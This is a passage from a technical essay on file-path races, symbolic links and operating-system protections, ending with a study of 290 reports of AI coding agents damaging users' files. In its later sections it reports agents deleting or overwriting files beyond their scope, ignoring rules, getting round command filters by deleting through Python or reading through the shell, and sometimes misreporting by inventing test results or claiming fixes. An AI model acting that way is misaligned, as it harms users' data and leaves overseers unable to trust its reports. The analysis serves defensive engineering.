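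They never saw an attack succeed with even one extra round, so they tested the formula on a program that paused at every step to make the races easy for the attacker to win. When the pauses had a fixed length, the attacker won nearly every time, even for fairly large *k*. When the pauses had random lengths, successful attacks on Linux fell from 99,992 in 100,000 with no extra rounds to 43,479 with one and 550 with five, much as the formula predicts.

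Borisov and colleagues defeated the defence the following year. Their attack succeeded against the recommended seven rounds in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 of 100 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris, and it could succeed against more than 100 rounds. They also defeated a stronger version in which the program makes its calls in an unpredictable order. They concluded that privileged programs must never use access().

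The defense wrongly assumed that an attacker has a low chance of winning each race. Dean and Hu had measured how often an attack succeeded when the attacker did not influence the program's timing. Borisov and colleagues found ways to influence that timing and to synchronize with the program. If the formula applied to their FreeBSD result, 92 wins in 100 would mean that they won each race about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, a program would need around 3,100 extra rounds to bring the attacker's chance of success back down to 10⁻¹⁵. The original paper's arithmetic was sound, but *p*, the chance of winning each race, depended on what the attacker did and was not a fixed property of the computer.

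*Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, 2008) proposed a repaired version of the repeated-race defense that requires no change to the operating system. David Wagner co-authored both this paper and the attack on the original defense. Tsafrir and colleagues assume that an attacker can win many such races with certainty, so their design can't rely on each race being hard to win.

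### No attacker is needed

In October 2025 a check-to-use race between two copies of an Amazon program took down DynamoDB, a database service, in one of the main regions of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence. Several copies of the program keep the service's network addresses up to date by applying plans that another program produces. Before applying a plan, each copy checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. One copy made this check and then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile another copy applied a much newer plan. The slow copy's check was now out of date, but it did not check again, and it overwrote the newer plan with its older one. The other copy then deleted the older plan as out of date, which removed every address for the service in the region.

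The automation could not repair the result, so engineers had to step in. Customers could not connect properly to the database for almost three hours, and problems in other services lasted into the next afternoon. Each address update was a transaction, so two copies could not leave a half-written record, but this did not prevent the failure because the check was outside the transaction. If each update had compared the ages of the plans within the same transaction, it would have rejected the old plan.

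The same thing can happen to a file in Ana's project. An agent reads a settings file and prepares a new version with one line changed. Before the agent writes it, Ana saves her own change to the file from her editor. The agent then overwrites the whole file, and Ana's change is lost. The agent could also overwrite changes made by a build that regenerates the file, or by a second agent that switches the project to another branch. A permission check wouldn't prevent any of these losses, because Ana, the build and both agents are all allowed to write the file.

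Bishop and Dilger define trusted users as those who will not change what a name refers to between the check and the use, which fits these cases better than the everyday sense of "trusted". By their definition, a build script running under Ana's own account is untrusted, even if its purpose is harmless.

### A shorter interval or a single lookup

An obvious response is to move the check as close as possible to the action. Against unrelated changes this works well. Suppose some background job replaces a file at random moments, about once an hour. The chance that it does so within a given 30 seconds is about 0.8%, and within a given millisecond about one in 3.6 million. A harness that repeats its check just before acting would avoid most accidents of this kind. (The agent's own pauses between tool calls are far longer than the gap between two system calls, and they raise problems of their own.)

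The calculation assumes that the file changes at a time unrelated to the check. An attacker breaks that assumption by watching for the check or lengthening the interval between the check and the use. Some ordinary programs break it too. A formatter that runs on every save will change the file just after the agent writes it, which may be when the agent is checking the result and preparing its next edit.

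A short interval between check and use may also depend on details of the machine that are not guaranteed to stay the same. Dean and Hu's analysis suggested that on one version of Linux, with a single processor and administrator's rights, one extra round might be enough to stop the attack with certainty. They strongly advised against relying on this, because the program might later run on a machine with more processors and the kernel's undocumented behaviour could change.

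Removing the second lookup makes the attacker's speed irrelevant. The program opens the file once, checks whatever it can through the handle, and reads or writes through that same handle. No change to the name can redirect the handle, so the program could wait an hour between checking and writing and still reach the file it checked. Sendmail's programmers used this method to repair the fault that Bishop and Dilger found.

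A program that holds a handle keeps using the same file, but the file's contents can still change. Bishop and Dilger treat this as a separate danger for programs that read a file, because changing the text may be enough to mislead the program. If Ana's editor saves in place while an agent holds a handle, her new text appears in the file the agent has open. If the editor instead saves by renaming a new file over the old one, the agent's handle still refers to the old file. The agent can still write to that file, but it no longer has a name in the project, so Ana will never see the change. A handle doesn't help with deletion either, because the usual Unix call for deleting a file accepts only a name.

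## What did operating systems change, and what did each change leave open?

Since the 1990s, operating systems have gained three kinds of protection against names that lead to the wrong file. A program can have the kernel refuse links, restrict a whole lookup to one part of the disk, or hold a handle instead of relying on the name. Developers built most of these measures to protect privileged programs from hostile users. An agent, by contrast, usually runs under its user's own account and may meet a link that the user made on purpose.

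### Refusing links

For new files, the protection is exclusive creation. A Unix program can create a file with the O_EXCL flag, which makes the call fail if anything already has that name. The check and the creation happen in one atomic step. CS50's *open, openat, creat*, a version of the Linux manual page, adds that the kernel doesn't follow symbolic links when this flag is used. An agent that mistakes a link with a missing target for a free name therefore gets an error instead of creating a file wherever the link points.

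Exclusive creation can't help with editing, because the file has to exist already. For existing files, the O_NOFOLLOW flag makes the call fail if the last name in the path is a symbolic link. If notes.txt in Ana's project is a link to her team's file, /srv/notes.txt, a tool that uses O_NOFOLLOW gets an error and doesn't change the team's file. It gets the same error even if Ana wants the agent to edit the team's file through that link. Exclusive creation and O_NOFOLLOW both check only the last name for a link. An agent that writes to shared/report.txt still changes the file in /srv/data, because the link comes earlier in the path.

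In *Securing Path Resolution*, Aleksa Sarai, a Linux developer who works on container software, uses the path /foo/bar/shadow to show the limits of O_NOFOLLOW. The flag is enough if only shadow might be a link. If bar might be one, the program can check the path first. But neither measure works if somebody replaces bar with a link during the lookup.

An administrator can also stop the kernel from following any symbolic link on a file system by mounting it with the nosymfollow option. Nissler added this option to Linux long after several BSD systems had offered it. Programs can still create links and read the paths stored in them. The option is unsuitable for a disk that holds ordinary projects, because it also blocks the many links that are there deliberately.

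Linux restricts which symbolic links a program can follow, even if the program doesn't request this protection. The restriction applies in directories such as /tmp, where every user may create files but may delete only their own (Unix calls such a directory "sticky"). In a typical fault, a program with administrator's rights wrote to a temporary file by name. If another user had already made that name a link to a system file, the program damaged the system file. In *fs*, the message that proposed the restriction for the standard kernel, Cook (2012) points to a public list with hundreds of such faults. Under the new rule, the kernel follows a symbolic link in a sticky directory open to everyone only if the link belongs to the user following it or to the directory's owner.

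A companion rule limits who can create hard links. Ubuntu's *File handling* gives the example of /etc/shadow, which stores password data. If home directories and system files were on the same partition, any user could once create a hard link to that file, giving it a second name in their own home directory. A privileged program that refused symbolic links might still open the file by that name. Users can now create hard links only to files that they own or can both read and write. The Linux kernel documentation's *Documentation for /proc/sys/fs/* describes two similar settings for programs that expect to create a new file in a shared directory. When these are on, the kernel refuses to open an existing file or named pipe there if it belongs to someone else, unless that person owns the directory.

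These rules don't prevent accidents in Ana's project. Her folder isn't open to every user, so the restriction on symbolic links doesn't apply there. Even in /tmp, the links that she, her build scripts and her agents create all belong to her account, and the kernel follows them for any program that runs under that account.

On Windows, the main problem is junctions. Ordinary users can't create symbolic links unless someone has turned on developer mode, but they can create a junction to any folder. Microsoft's *RedirectionGuard* (2025) gives the example of a service that runs with full system rights and empties its own temporary folder. If a user has replaced that folder with a junction to the Windows system folder, the service deletes system files. Microsoft published 42 vulnerabilities involving redirected paths in 2024, and 32 of them depended on a junction that an attacker had created.

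RedirectionGuard makes Windows record whether the person who creates or changes a junction is an administrator. A program that has turned the protection on refuses to follow junctions from ordinary users, but it still follows junctions older than the feature, which have no such record. Microsoft had already solved much of its hard link problem by requiring certain rights over the target file. It considered a similar rule for junctions but decided that this would break too many legitimate uses. The protection also can't help if an attacker can tell the program which path to delete.

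Programs have to opt in. Microsoft names three that had opted in by 2025 in test versions of Windows, including the service that installs software. Microsoft had announced the project five years earlier, according to Unit 42, a security research group.

RedirectionGuard allows or blocks a junction based on who created it, which is a poor guide to whether the junction is expected. The package manager lerna, which created the junction in Fauske's bug report, normally runs as an ordinary user, so a harness with the protection turned on would refuse lerna's harmless junctions but follow one that an administrator had mistakenly pointed at the wrong folder.

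### Restricting the whole lookup

Refusing links is both too strict and too weak for many programs. A tool that works in Ana's project might reasonably follow links from one part of the project to another, as long as they never lead outside it. The kernel has to enforce that limit at every step of the lookup.

David Drysdale proposed a flag for this purpose, O_BENEATH, to Linux developers in 2014. Sarai (2019), in *open*, traces it to Capsicum, a FreeBSD security project, and describes a later variant by Al Viro. Developers discussing Viro's version concluded that the one flag did too much and should be split into several. Sarai took up the work in 2018 and posted 15 versions in just over a year. This work led to openat2, a new system call added in Linux 5.6 in 2020.

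Corbet (2019), in *Restricting path name lookup with openat2()*, explains that openat2 had to be a new call because the existing one, openat, ignores any flag it doesn't recognize. If a program used openat to ask an older kernel to stay inside a directory, the kernel would ignore the restriction and open the file anyway, and the program would continue as if it were protected. Changing openat to reject unknown flags would have broken existing programs. The new call returns an error for unknown flags.

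FreeBSD's O_BENEATH had a bug that made it "effectively insecure", according to the Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*. Linux adopted the idea from FreeBSD, and FreeBSD 13 later fixed the problem by replacing O_BENEATH with a flag based on the Linux version.

A program gives openat2 a handle to a starting directory, a path and a set of flags. The table shows how each flag changes the result in the earlier example. There, the program starts in /home/ana/shop and asks for shared/../notes.txt, where shared is a link to /srv/data. Without any flags, the kernel opens /srv/notes.txt.

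| Flag | Rule for every part of the path | Result for shared/../notes.txt |
|---|---|---|
| RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS | Refuse any symbolic link | An error at shared |
| RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS | Refuse "magic links", which the kernel generates itself, mostly under /proc | Opens /srv/notes.txt, because shared is an ordinary link |
| RESOLVE_NO_XDEV | Refuse to cross into another mount, including a bind mount | Opens /srv/notes.txt if everything is on one mount, otherwise an error |
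| RESOLVE_BENEATH | Refuse to leave the starting directory, and refuse absolute paths and links | An error at shared |
| RESOLVE_IN_ROOT | Treat the starting directory as the root of the whole system | Looks for srv/data inside the project, and probably finds nothing |
| RESOLVE_CACHED | Fail unless the kernel can answer from its memory of recent lookups | Opens /srv/notes.txt, or an error and the program tries again |

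RESOLVE_CACHED is for speed. Magic links matter mostly for containers. One of them leads directly to the program file a process is running, and in 2019 attackers could use it from inside a container to overwrite runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and many similar tools.

None of the flags leads to the project's own notes.txt, the file a reader of the path would expect. They can produce an error in place of a wrong file, which is much better for an agent because the error immediately contradicts its false belief. But the harness still has to find out what the agent meant.

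Path lookups that use RESOLVE_BENEATH or RESOLVE_IN_ROOT are also subject to a race. If someone moves a folder after the kernel has entered it, and the next part of the path is "..", the folder's new parent may lie outside the permitted directory. When the kernel can't rule this out, the call fails with an error indicating that the program can try again. Chroot, an older call that gives a whole process a different root directory, lacks this safeguard.

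Even the strictest of these checks fails to prevent several faults. Suppose old-logs in Ana's project is a relative symbolic link to logs, which holds this year's files. RESOLVE_BENEATH allows the link because its target is inside the project, so an agent that opens a file in old-logs, meaning to clear an old log, will clear one of this year's instead. Every flag in the table allows hard links, because a hard link is an ordinary name for a file. Bind mounts are also allowed unless the program adds RESOLVE_NO_XDEV. The Linux man-pages warn against using that flag or RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS routinely, because users rely on both bind mounts and symbolic links.

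The openat2 call also only opens files and directories. To create a directory safely, a program must use it to get a handle to the parent directory, then call mkdirat to create the new directory inside that parent. Deleting and renaming safely also require opening the parent first.

### os.Root, and a function that returned text

Most programmers don't make system calls directly, so they get this protection only if their language offers it. Go has offered it since version 1.24, released in 2025, through a feature called os.Root. A program opens a directory as a root and then uses the root's functions to read, create or delete files by relative name. These functions follow links that stay inside the directory and return an error for links that lead outside it.

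Neil recommends it wherever a program joins a fixed directory to a file name from outside, such as when it unpacks an archive. A command-line program that writes wherever its user chooses should not use it, because the user is entitled to choose any file. The first version couldn't rename files or create links, but the current one can.

The documentation in its source code, Go (2024), is frank about the limits:

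- The functions do not stop at mounts, and they allow access to device files and to the special files under /proc.
- They refuse every absolute link. A link in Ana's project that stores the path /home/ana/shop/config fails even though its target is inside the project.
- On Unix, the functions that change a file's permissions, owner or timestamps still contain a race. If someone replaces the file with a link during the call, the change may apply to the link itself.
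- When Go runs on top of JavaScript, the check for links is open to check-to-use races, and os.Root can't guarantee that an operation stays inside the directory.
- The function that creates a symbolic link doesn't check where the new link points.

On most systems a root holds a handle to its directory, so it follows the directory through a rename, which an agent's user might not expect. If Ana renames shop to shop-2025 and creates a new, empty shop, a harness that opened the root before the rename keeps writing to shop-2025. That is the folder the harness started with, but the path in the agent's transcript now refers to the new one. On Windows this can't happen, because the open handle prevents anyone from renaming the directory.

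An older Go function, SecureJoin, shows why os.Root opens the file itself. SecureJoin takes a root directory and an untrusted path, follows the links as if the root directory were the top of the disk, and returns the resulting path as text. That path contains no links or double dots and always lies inside the root. Container programs used SecureJoin for years. In the documentation of *filepath securejoin*, its maintainers now call the function "fundamentally unsafe" against anyone who can change part of the path after it returns.

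The path that SecureJoin returns can be correct and still be useless a moment later, because the kernel resolves it again when the program opens the file. More careful checks inside SecureJoin can't prevent this, because the function returns the path as text.

The replacement functions return a handle. One of them creates a chain of directories and returns a handle to the last one, because a program that created the directories and then opened the last one by name could get a different directory. The replacement functions also stop with an error at a missing directory or a link whose target doesn't exist, whereas SecureJoin treated missing names as real directories.

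A program that needs a path as text, perhaps to show it to a user, can partly protect itself. neilbrown (2022), in *The trouble with symbolic links*, suggests resolving all the links first, running any checks on the resulting path, and then opening it with RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS. The resolved path contains no links, so if the kernel finds one, somebody has inserted it since the check, and the call fails. This method keeps the path that the user saw, but it would not detect that someone had replaced one ordinary folder with another.

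### Opening a path one handle at a time

Handles let a program avoid the second lookup, on Linux and on other systems. The basic call is openat, which takes a handle to a directory and a path that starts from there. According to Go's *proposal* for os.Root, all the modern Unix systems known to its author have this call, and Windows has an equivalent. On its own, openat does not keep a program inside that directory, because it accepts absolute paths, follows links and lets ".." lead out of it. A program can use openat safely by opening one name in the path at a time.

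Suppose an agent asks for reports/2026/summary.txt in Ana's project. The harness could open it as follows:

1. It opens /home/ana/shop and keeps the handle. This step relies on a full path, so the harness should do it once, at the start of the session.
2. It opens reports from the project handle and tells the kernel to accept only a real directory, not a link.
3. It opens 2026 from the reports handle with the same conditions.
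4. It opens summary.txt from the 2026 handle and again refuses a link.
5. It checks the file through the last handle, for example to see whether it is an ordinary file and how many names it has, and then reads or writes through that same handle.

Suppose a build job renames reports and puts a link to /srv/data in its place. If this happens before step 2, the harness reaches the link and stops. If it happens between steps 2 and 3, the handle still refers to the original folder, and step 3 finds 2026 there. The build job can't redirect the harness to /srv/data at any point. O_NOFOLLOW guards only the last name in a path, which is enough here because every path has just one name.

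If the build job replaces the reports folder with another ordinary folder of the same name before step 2, the harness will accept it, because it only requires an ordinary folder. To detect the replacement, the harness would have to record the identifying number of the folder the agent saw earlier and compare it with the new folder's number.

The method becomes harder when a program needs to allow some links. The program then has to read the path stored in each link, work through it in the same way, count the links it follows in case they form a loop, and determine what ".." should mean at every stage. Sarai (2026), in *Path Safety “in the Trenches”*, calls this "very finicky" and points programmers to code that already does it, including os.Root, systemd (the Linux service manager), and Sarai's own library, libpathrs. The method is also slower than a single call. Neil warns that os.Root can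 be much slower than ordinary functions for paths with many parts.

Handles only partly fix deletion. Unix has a delete call that takes a handle to the parent directory and a name, so the harness can be sure that the file it deletes is in the 2026 folder it opened. But the kernel still looks up the name summary.txt when the call runs. If Ana's editor has just saved a new summary.txt by renaming a fresh file over the old one, the harness deletes her new file, even if it had checked the old one through a handle. On Windows, a program can delete a file through a handle to the file itself, which closes this gap.

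### The confused deputy

Programmers usually think of handles as a way to prevent races. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives an older argument for them, which would hold even if nothing on the disk ever changed.

Hardy describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a computer that many customers shared. The operators had given the compiler the right to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing file. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one named the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

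Hardy's compiler, the "deputy" of the title, was acting for two parties, the operators and the customer, and each had given it different rights. When it opened a file by name, it had no way to specify whose rights to use, so the system applied all of them. The failure involved no link and no change between a check and a use. The printing program that might print the payroll for Ben has the same problem, and access() was an attempt to solve it by having the program check the other party's rights first.

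Hardy's remedy was to pass a capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. A customer who can't write to the billing file has no capability for it, so can't pass one. A Unix file handle is close to a capability. If Ben's own process opens letter.txt and gives the printing program the handle, the kernel checks Ben's rights as it opens the file, so the printing program doesn't have to. The second process that Dean and Hu discussed works in the same way, and their impossibility proof doesn't rule it out, because the kernel checks the rights and opens the file in a single step.

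Container programs have suffered from the same weakness. They use the administrator's rights to set up a container while partly following instructions from whoever supplied the container. Sarai (2025) says in *Path Safety in the Trenches* that the most effective attacks on these programs have generally involved the file system, often in "confused-deputy style".

Capsicum, which Robert Watson and colleagues introduced in 2010, applies Hardy's idea to FreeBSD. A program opens what it needs and then enters "capability mode", which it can't leave. From then on it can't open anything by absolute path, but it can use the handles it already holds and open files beneath any directory for which it holds a handle. Each handle can also carry limited rights, such as permission to read but not write. FreeBSD has included Capsicum by default since version 10, but each program needs changes to use it, because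 the program must know in advance what to open.

If Ana's harness could give a tool only a handle to old-logs, the tool couldn't damage her other files even if it misread the request. But this depends on someone opening the right folder. If the agent confuses old-logs with logs-old, the harness will pass the tool a valid handle to the folder Ana wanted to keep.

### Limiting where effects can fall

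The protections that a program requests when it opens a file work only in programs written to use them. When an agent runs a build command through the shell, the build script may open files without these protections. Landlock, a feature of Linux since 2021, covers such programs too. A process can specify which directories it and the programs it starts may read or change, and the kernel enforces these limits. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes its purpose as restricting "ambient rights", the rights that a process has because of the account it runs under. Any process can restrict itself this way without an administrator's help. An example in the Linux kernel documentation allows reading under /usr and denies all other file access that the rules cover.

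Suppose Ana's harness uses Landlock to let the shell change files only under /home/ana/shop. A command that writes to shared/report.txt then fails, because the file is really in /srv/data. The same limit would have protected everything outside the project from the tilde accident described earlier. But Landlock still allows the agent to delete logs-old instead of old-logs, or to clear this year's logs through a link that stays inside the project, because its rules cover where the agent may make changes, not which change it intended. The limits also have to be wide enough for legitimate work. For a coding agent, this usually means the whole project, which is often what the user would least like to lose.

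The table compares the main measures.

| Measure | Fault it removes | Fault it leaves | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive creation | Creating a file through an existing link, or over an existing file | Links earlier in the path, and all edits to existing files | Unix systems, when a program asks for it |
| O_NOFOLLOW | A symbolic link as the last name | Links earlier in the path, and hard links | Unix systems, when a program asks for it |
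| Linux link restrictions | Other users' symbolic links in shared temporary directories | Links elsewhere, and links from the same account | Whole Linux systems, unless the administrator turns them off |
| RedirectionGuard | Junctions from ordinary users | Junctions from administrators or from before the feature | Some Windows services |
| openat2 with RESOLVE_BENEATH | Paths that lead out of a chosen directory | A wrong file inside the directory, hard links, and bind mounts | Linux since 5.6, with an equivalent in FreeBSD 13 |
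| os.Root | The same, and for deletion and renaming too | The same, and device files | Go programs that adopt it |
| One handle at a time | Names that change after the program has opened them | A replacement made earlier, changed contents, and the last name in a Unix deletion | systemd, Samba, libpathrs and os.Root |
| Capsicum | Access to anything outside the handles a program holds | A handle to the wrong thing | FreeBSD programs that adopt it |
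| Landlock | Effects outside permitted directories, including those of other programs that a command starts | A wrong file inside them | Linux, when a process restricts itself |

### Why adoption took decades

When Cook proposed the rule about links in temporary directories again in 2012, people had been discussing it since 1996, although it is only a few lines of code. According to Cook's message, some developers objected that the rule violated POSIX, the standard for Unix systems. Others feared that it would break unknown programs, although nobody had found one that relied on the old behaviour. Others said that programs should use exclusive creation instead, and Cook replied that people kept writing new programs that didn't. Developers also disagreed about whether the code belonged in the kernel's core file code or in a security module. By then, Ubuntu had already been using the restrictions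 for a year and a half, with little disruption.

Rules inside the kernel at least protect old programs without changes, whereas programmers must rewrite those programs to use handles. *The long road to a fix for CVE-2021-20316* (Corbet, 2022) describes how much work this took for Samba, which lets Unix machines share files with Windows ones. In May 2019 a researcher reported that Samba checked whether a new directory would be inside the shared folder and then created it by path, so someone could insert a link between the two steps. Samba's developers soon realized that nearly everything in the program worked by path and had the same fault. One of them, Jeremy Allison, contributed 1,638 changes over the next two years, most of them to replace paths with handles. Because the fault was still open, the developers had to do this work in public without saying why, and they described it as modernization.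 They released the repaired version in September 2021 but couldn't repair older versions.

The rewrite also made Samba slower. According to a TrueNAS request for a similar feature, *Add O_RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS to OS for 13.1-stable*, Samba later used RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS to recover some of the lost speed. Samba can first try opening the whole path with this flag, and if the kernel finds no symbolic links, Samba can skip the slower checks.

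Programmers' tools lagged behind too. The standard GNU C library had no function for openat2 until Zanella (2025), in *linux*, added one in December 2025, more than five years after the kernel gained the call. Until then, C programmers had to call it by number. According to the project page of libpathrs' *avoidable vulnerabilities*, almost all languages offer "substandard" functions for such work. In most languages, the obvious approach is to pass a path as text, which works in every test because nobody moves a folder during the test.

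People also rely on old behaviour. When runc's developers moved much of their code to handles, after three vulnerabilities that became public in November 2025, they found that some people used links with missing targets, which SecureJoin had silently accepted. They had to imitate the old behaviour by working out the path as text first. The move also conflicted with AppArmor, a Linux security system that applies rules to paths. runc had begun to open system settings through a private handle to /proc, so the paths AppArmor checked no longer began with /proc. AppArmor therefore treated the settings as files under /sys and refused access. Sarai had written openat2 six years before and was still giving talks in 2026 to persuade people to use it. Sarai's remaining tasks for runc included a deeper check of all its code that works with paths.

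## What do reported accidents show about what agents know of their own actions?

The operating system protections described so far mostly guard against a name that leads to the wrong file, so how much they would help agents depends on how often that causes accidents. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files, in what they call the first systematic study of the problem. In some of the accidents, a name did lead to the wrong file, but in many more the agent reached the file it had named and should have left it alone.

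### Where the 290 reports come from

The 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are issues on GitHub, where several agent makers take fault reports. The rest comprise 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US register of security faults. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32 and Copilot for 28, and eight other harnesses account for the remaining 35. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

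They classed 158 of the reports as incidents, with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 as weaknesses, which are flaws that nobody had shown to cause harm. So only a little over half of the reports describe accidents in the ordinary sense. Some of the weaknesses are complaints that a harness keeps asking permission for things the user has already approved.

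Public reports can't show how often agents do damage, because nobody knows how many sessions or file operations they came from. The difference between Claude Code's 97 reports and Copilot's 28 may reflect how many users each has, or where each company takes complaints. People are also more likely to post about a lost home directory than about a file they restored in a minute.

The sample is also weighted towards the end of the period. GitHub numbers issues in the order they are filed, and at least 40 of the 97 Claude Code reports are numbered between 33,000 and 35,200, while the earliest are near 3,500.

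The reports are also not fully independent. Two entries appear to describe the same event, in which Google's Antigravity agent wiped a user's D: drive. Five complaints about Copilot erasing code have issue numbers from 14016 to 14021, so people filed them at nearly the same time, perhaps about one fault. Other entries each cover several losses. One covers a Codex user who lost more than 370 GB and at least eight others who reported the same behaviour. In that thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, another user describes losing about 240 GB after moving their Windows user folders to a second drive.

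Users can also blame the wrong program. In one report in the collection, a user running five agents couldn't tell which was deleting files. A developer publicly accused Claude Code of repeatedly discarding uncommitted changes, then traced the losses to a testing tool they had written.

Zhong and colleagues worked out their categories by labelling 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and they compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest and refined the definitions. They don't report how often its labels matched theirs. The labels for plain facts, such as whether files were deleted, are probably reliable. The distinction between a wrong goal and a wrong scope is less reliable, because it depends on what the user meant, which the labeller has to infer from a complaint.

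### What the agents noticed

Zhong and colleagues measured impact across the 207 incidents and exploits. For each question, they excluded reports with unknown values, so each percentage below is based on at most 207 reports.

Overwriting was the most common harm, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%. News stories are mostly about deletion, but an agent can also overwrite a file because it is wrong about what the file contains. In one report, Gemini's agent read only fragments of large files and then saved the fragments as whole files. Its attempt to recover them through Git made the loss worse. The agent had the correct paths but wrongly assumed that the text in its transcript was complete. A harness could prevent this by refusing to replace a whole file when the agent has read only part of it.

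In a similar accident, Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general office work, copied 110 legal documents and deleted the originals. The files on the disk were empty placeholders for documents kept in Apple's iCloud, so the copies were empty too. The agent needed to download the documents before copying them, and check that the copies weren't empty before deleting the originals.

The harm reached outside the project in 42% of the reports, affecting system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14% and secrets in 13%. In the other 58%, the harm stayed inside the project, where a sandbox normally lets the agent write.

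In 68% of the reports that show how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21%, it recognized the damage and apologized. In the remaining 11%, according to Zhong and colleagues, it "actively lies", for example by inventing test results or claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there.

"Lies" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. A user of Cline, another coding agent, reported that its editing tool emptied a file when it couldn't find the passage to replace, then returned a message saying it had restored the file. An agent that repeated that message would be wrong without being dishonest. The agent gave no accurate account of the damage in about four out of five reports.

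That share is probably higher than the share across all agents' mistakes, because users have little reason to report a mistake that the agent notices and repairs at once. But the collection also lacks damage that neither the agent nor the user has noticed. Among the reports that show whether the user noticed the damage, 83% of users noticed at once and 10% noticed later. The affected user never found out in the other 8%, and most of these were demonstrations by security researchers of secrets leaking silently.

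Of the losses with a known outcome, 40% couldn't be fully recovered. In 23% everything was gone, and in 17% part of it was, such as work that the user had not yet saved in Git. Another 29% took substantial effort to recover, and 31% were easy to recover. A reply in the forum thread *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything* explains that recovery tools usually fail on solid-state drives because a feature called TRIM lets the drive clear the space that deleted files occupied. The tools are much more likely to work on older hard disks.

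### Wrong goals and wrong names

Zhong and colleagues found a cause in the model in 168 of the 290 reports, in the harness in 218, and in the way users handled approvals in 105. A report can have more than one cause. The 290 reports include 83 weaknesses, many of them harness flaws that hadn't yet harmed anybody, so the higher count for harnesses doesn't show that they cause more damage than models.

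| Cause | Reports | Example | Would better path handling help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | The agent deletes a folder instead of renaming it | No |
| Wrong scope | 50 | The agent searches the whole home directory for a file in the project | Only if it also limits where the agent may go |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 | Faulty quotation marks change which folder a command deletes | Often |
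| Ignored instructions | 38 | The agent acknowledges a rule and then breaks it | No |
| Lost instructions | 28 | The harness condenses a long session and drops the user's rule | No |
| Prompt injection | 21 | A web page contains hidden orders to leak a password | Only by limiting what the agent can reach |
| Shell loophole | 77 | The harness blocks its own read tool, and the agent reads the file through the shell | Only if the operating system enforces the rule |
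| Filter that misses effects | 52 | The harness allows a command because its text looks harmless | Partly |
| Ill-fitting sandbox | 41 | The sandbox blocks the project's tests, so the user turns it off | No |
| Rigid policy | 130 | The harness allows every write in the project, including to a file of passwords | No |

A wrong goal is a cause in 76 reports, or 26% of the total. Its share of actual accidents is probably higher, because a flaw that nobody has triggered can't involve an agent pursuing the wrong goal. That share is at most 48%, which it would reach if all 76 reports were among the 158 incidents.

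Zhong and colleagues count 130 reports of a "wrong action", a category that covers wrong goals, wrong scope and incorrect tool use. Only 27 of those involve incorrect tool use, so at least 103 involve a wrong goal or scope. Shortly after Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026, the investor Nick Davidov used it to organize his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. The software company Docker recounts in its series on such accidents that the agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. If an agent decides that a folder of photos is clutter, more reliable execution only makes it more likely to delete that folder.

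The paper has no separate category for cases where a name led to an unexpected place, but judging by its one-line descriptions, about 20 of the 290 reports resulted from such a name. Several involve the working directory. In one, a user interrupted Claude Code, its shell lost track of the current directory, and a deletion meant for a build folder ran at the top of the project. The fix is to give the full path or confirm the directory before deleting. Others involve wildcards, letter case, names that Windows reserves for devices, or confusion between Windows and the Linux system running inside it. Only one describes an agent doing damage by following a link or junction.

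Twenty in 290 is about 7%, though the real share could well be larger because one-line descriptions often omit the cause. Even so, the measures against links would clearly have prevented few of the reported accidents. The stronger reason for better path handling is how severe these accidents can be. In some of the 20 or so reports, agents deleted home directories or entire drives while trying to do something small and reasonable.

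### Filters that read the command

Harnesses try to catch dangerous shell commands with filters, which compare a command's text with a list of patterns and then allow the command, refuse it or ask the user. Codex has 120 default rules in 4,700 lines of code, Copilot has 122 in 5,600, and Claude Code has about 150. Cursor has none by default, but users can add their own.

In 52 reports, the filter checked the text of a command but didn't detect its effect. One reason is that many different commands can have the same effect. Codex blocked the standard delete program even in its most permissive mode, and the agent deleted files through Python instead. To prevent deletion by blocking programs, a harness would need a rule for every program that can delete a file, including any the agent writes.

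Conversely, one command can have many effects, depending on its arguments and the files it reads. Security researchers found that they could run arbitrary code on three agent platforms by supplying certain arguments to approved commands. Even an identical command that starts a script may delete different files on different days if somebody edits the script in between.

Filters also stop harmless work. One version of Claude Code for a code editor began every command with a change of directory, so the commands no longer matched the patterns users had approved, and users had to approve them again. Another report describes a filter that treated quoted text as a second command. Stricter rules tend to catch more dangerous commands but also interrupt more safe ones, and some users respond by approving everything.

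A filter, like the agent, has the command's text but no list of the files the command will change, so the filter is likely to pass commands that the agent has misjudged. Zhong and colleagues later built a file system that records the actual file changes.

### Junctions in a copy of the project

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The original post is gone, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* noted at the time. The fullest account is Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), on a Russian security news site.

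The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project on the same Windows machine. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, this was one of several repairs to software for analysing historical stock options, and most of the others went well. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would first delete the old copy.

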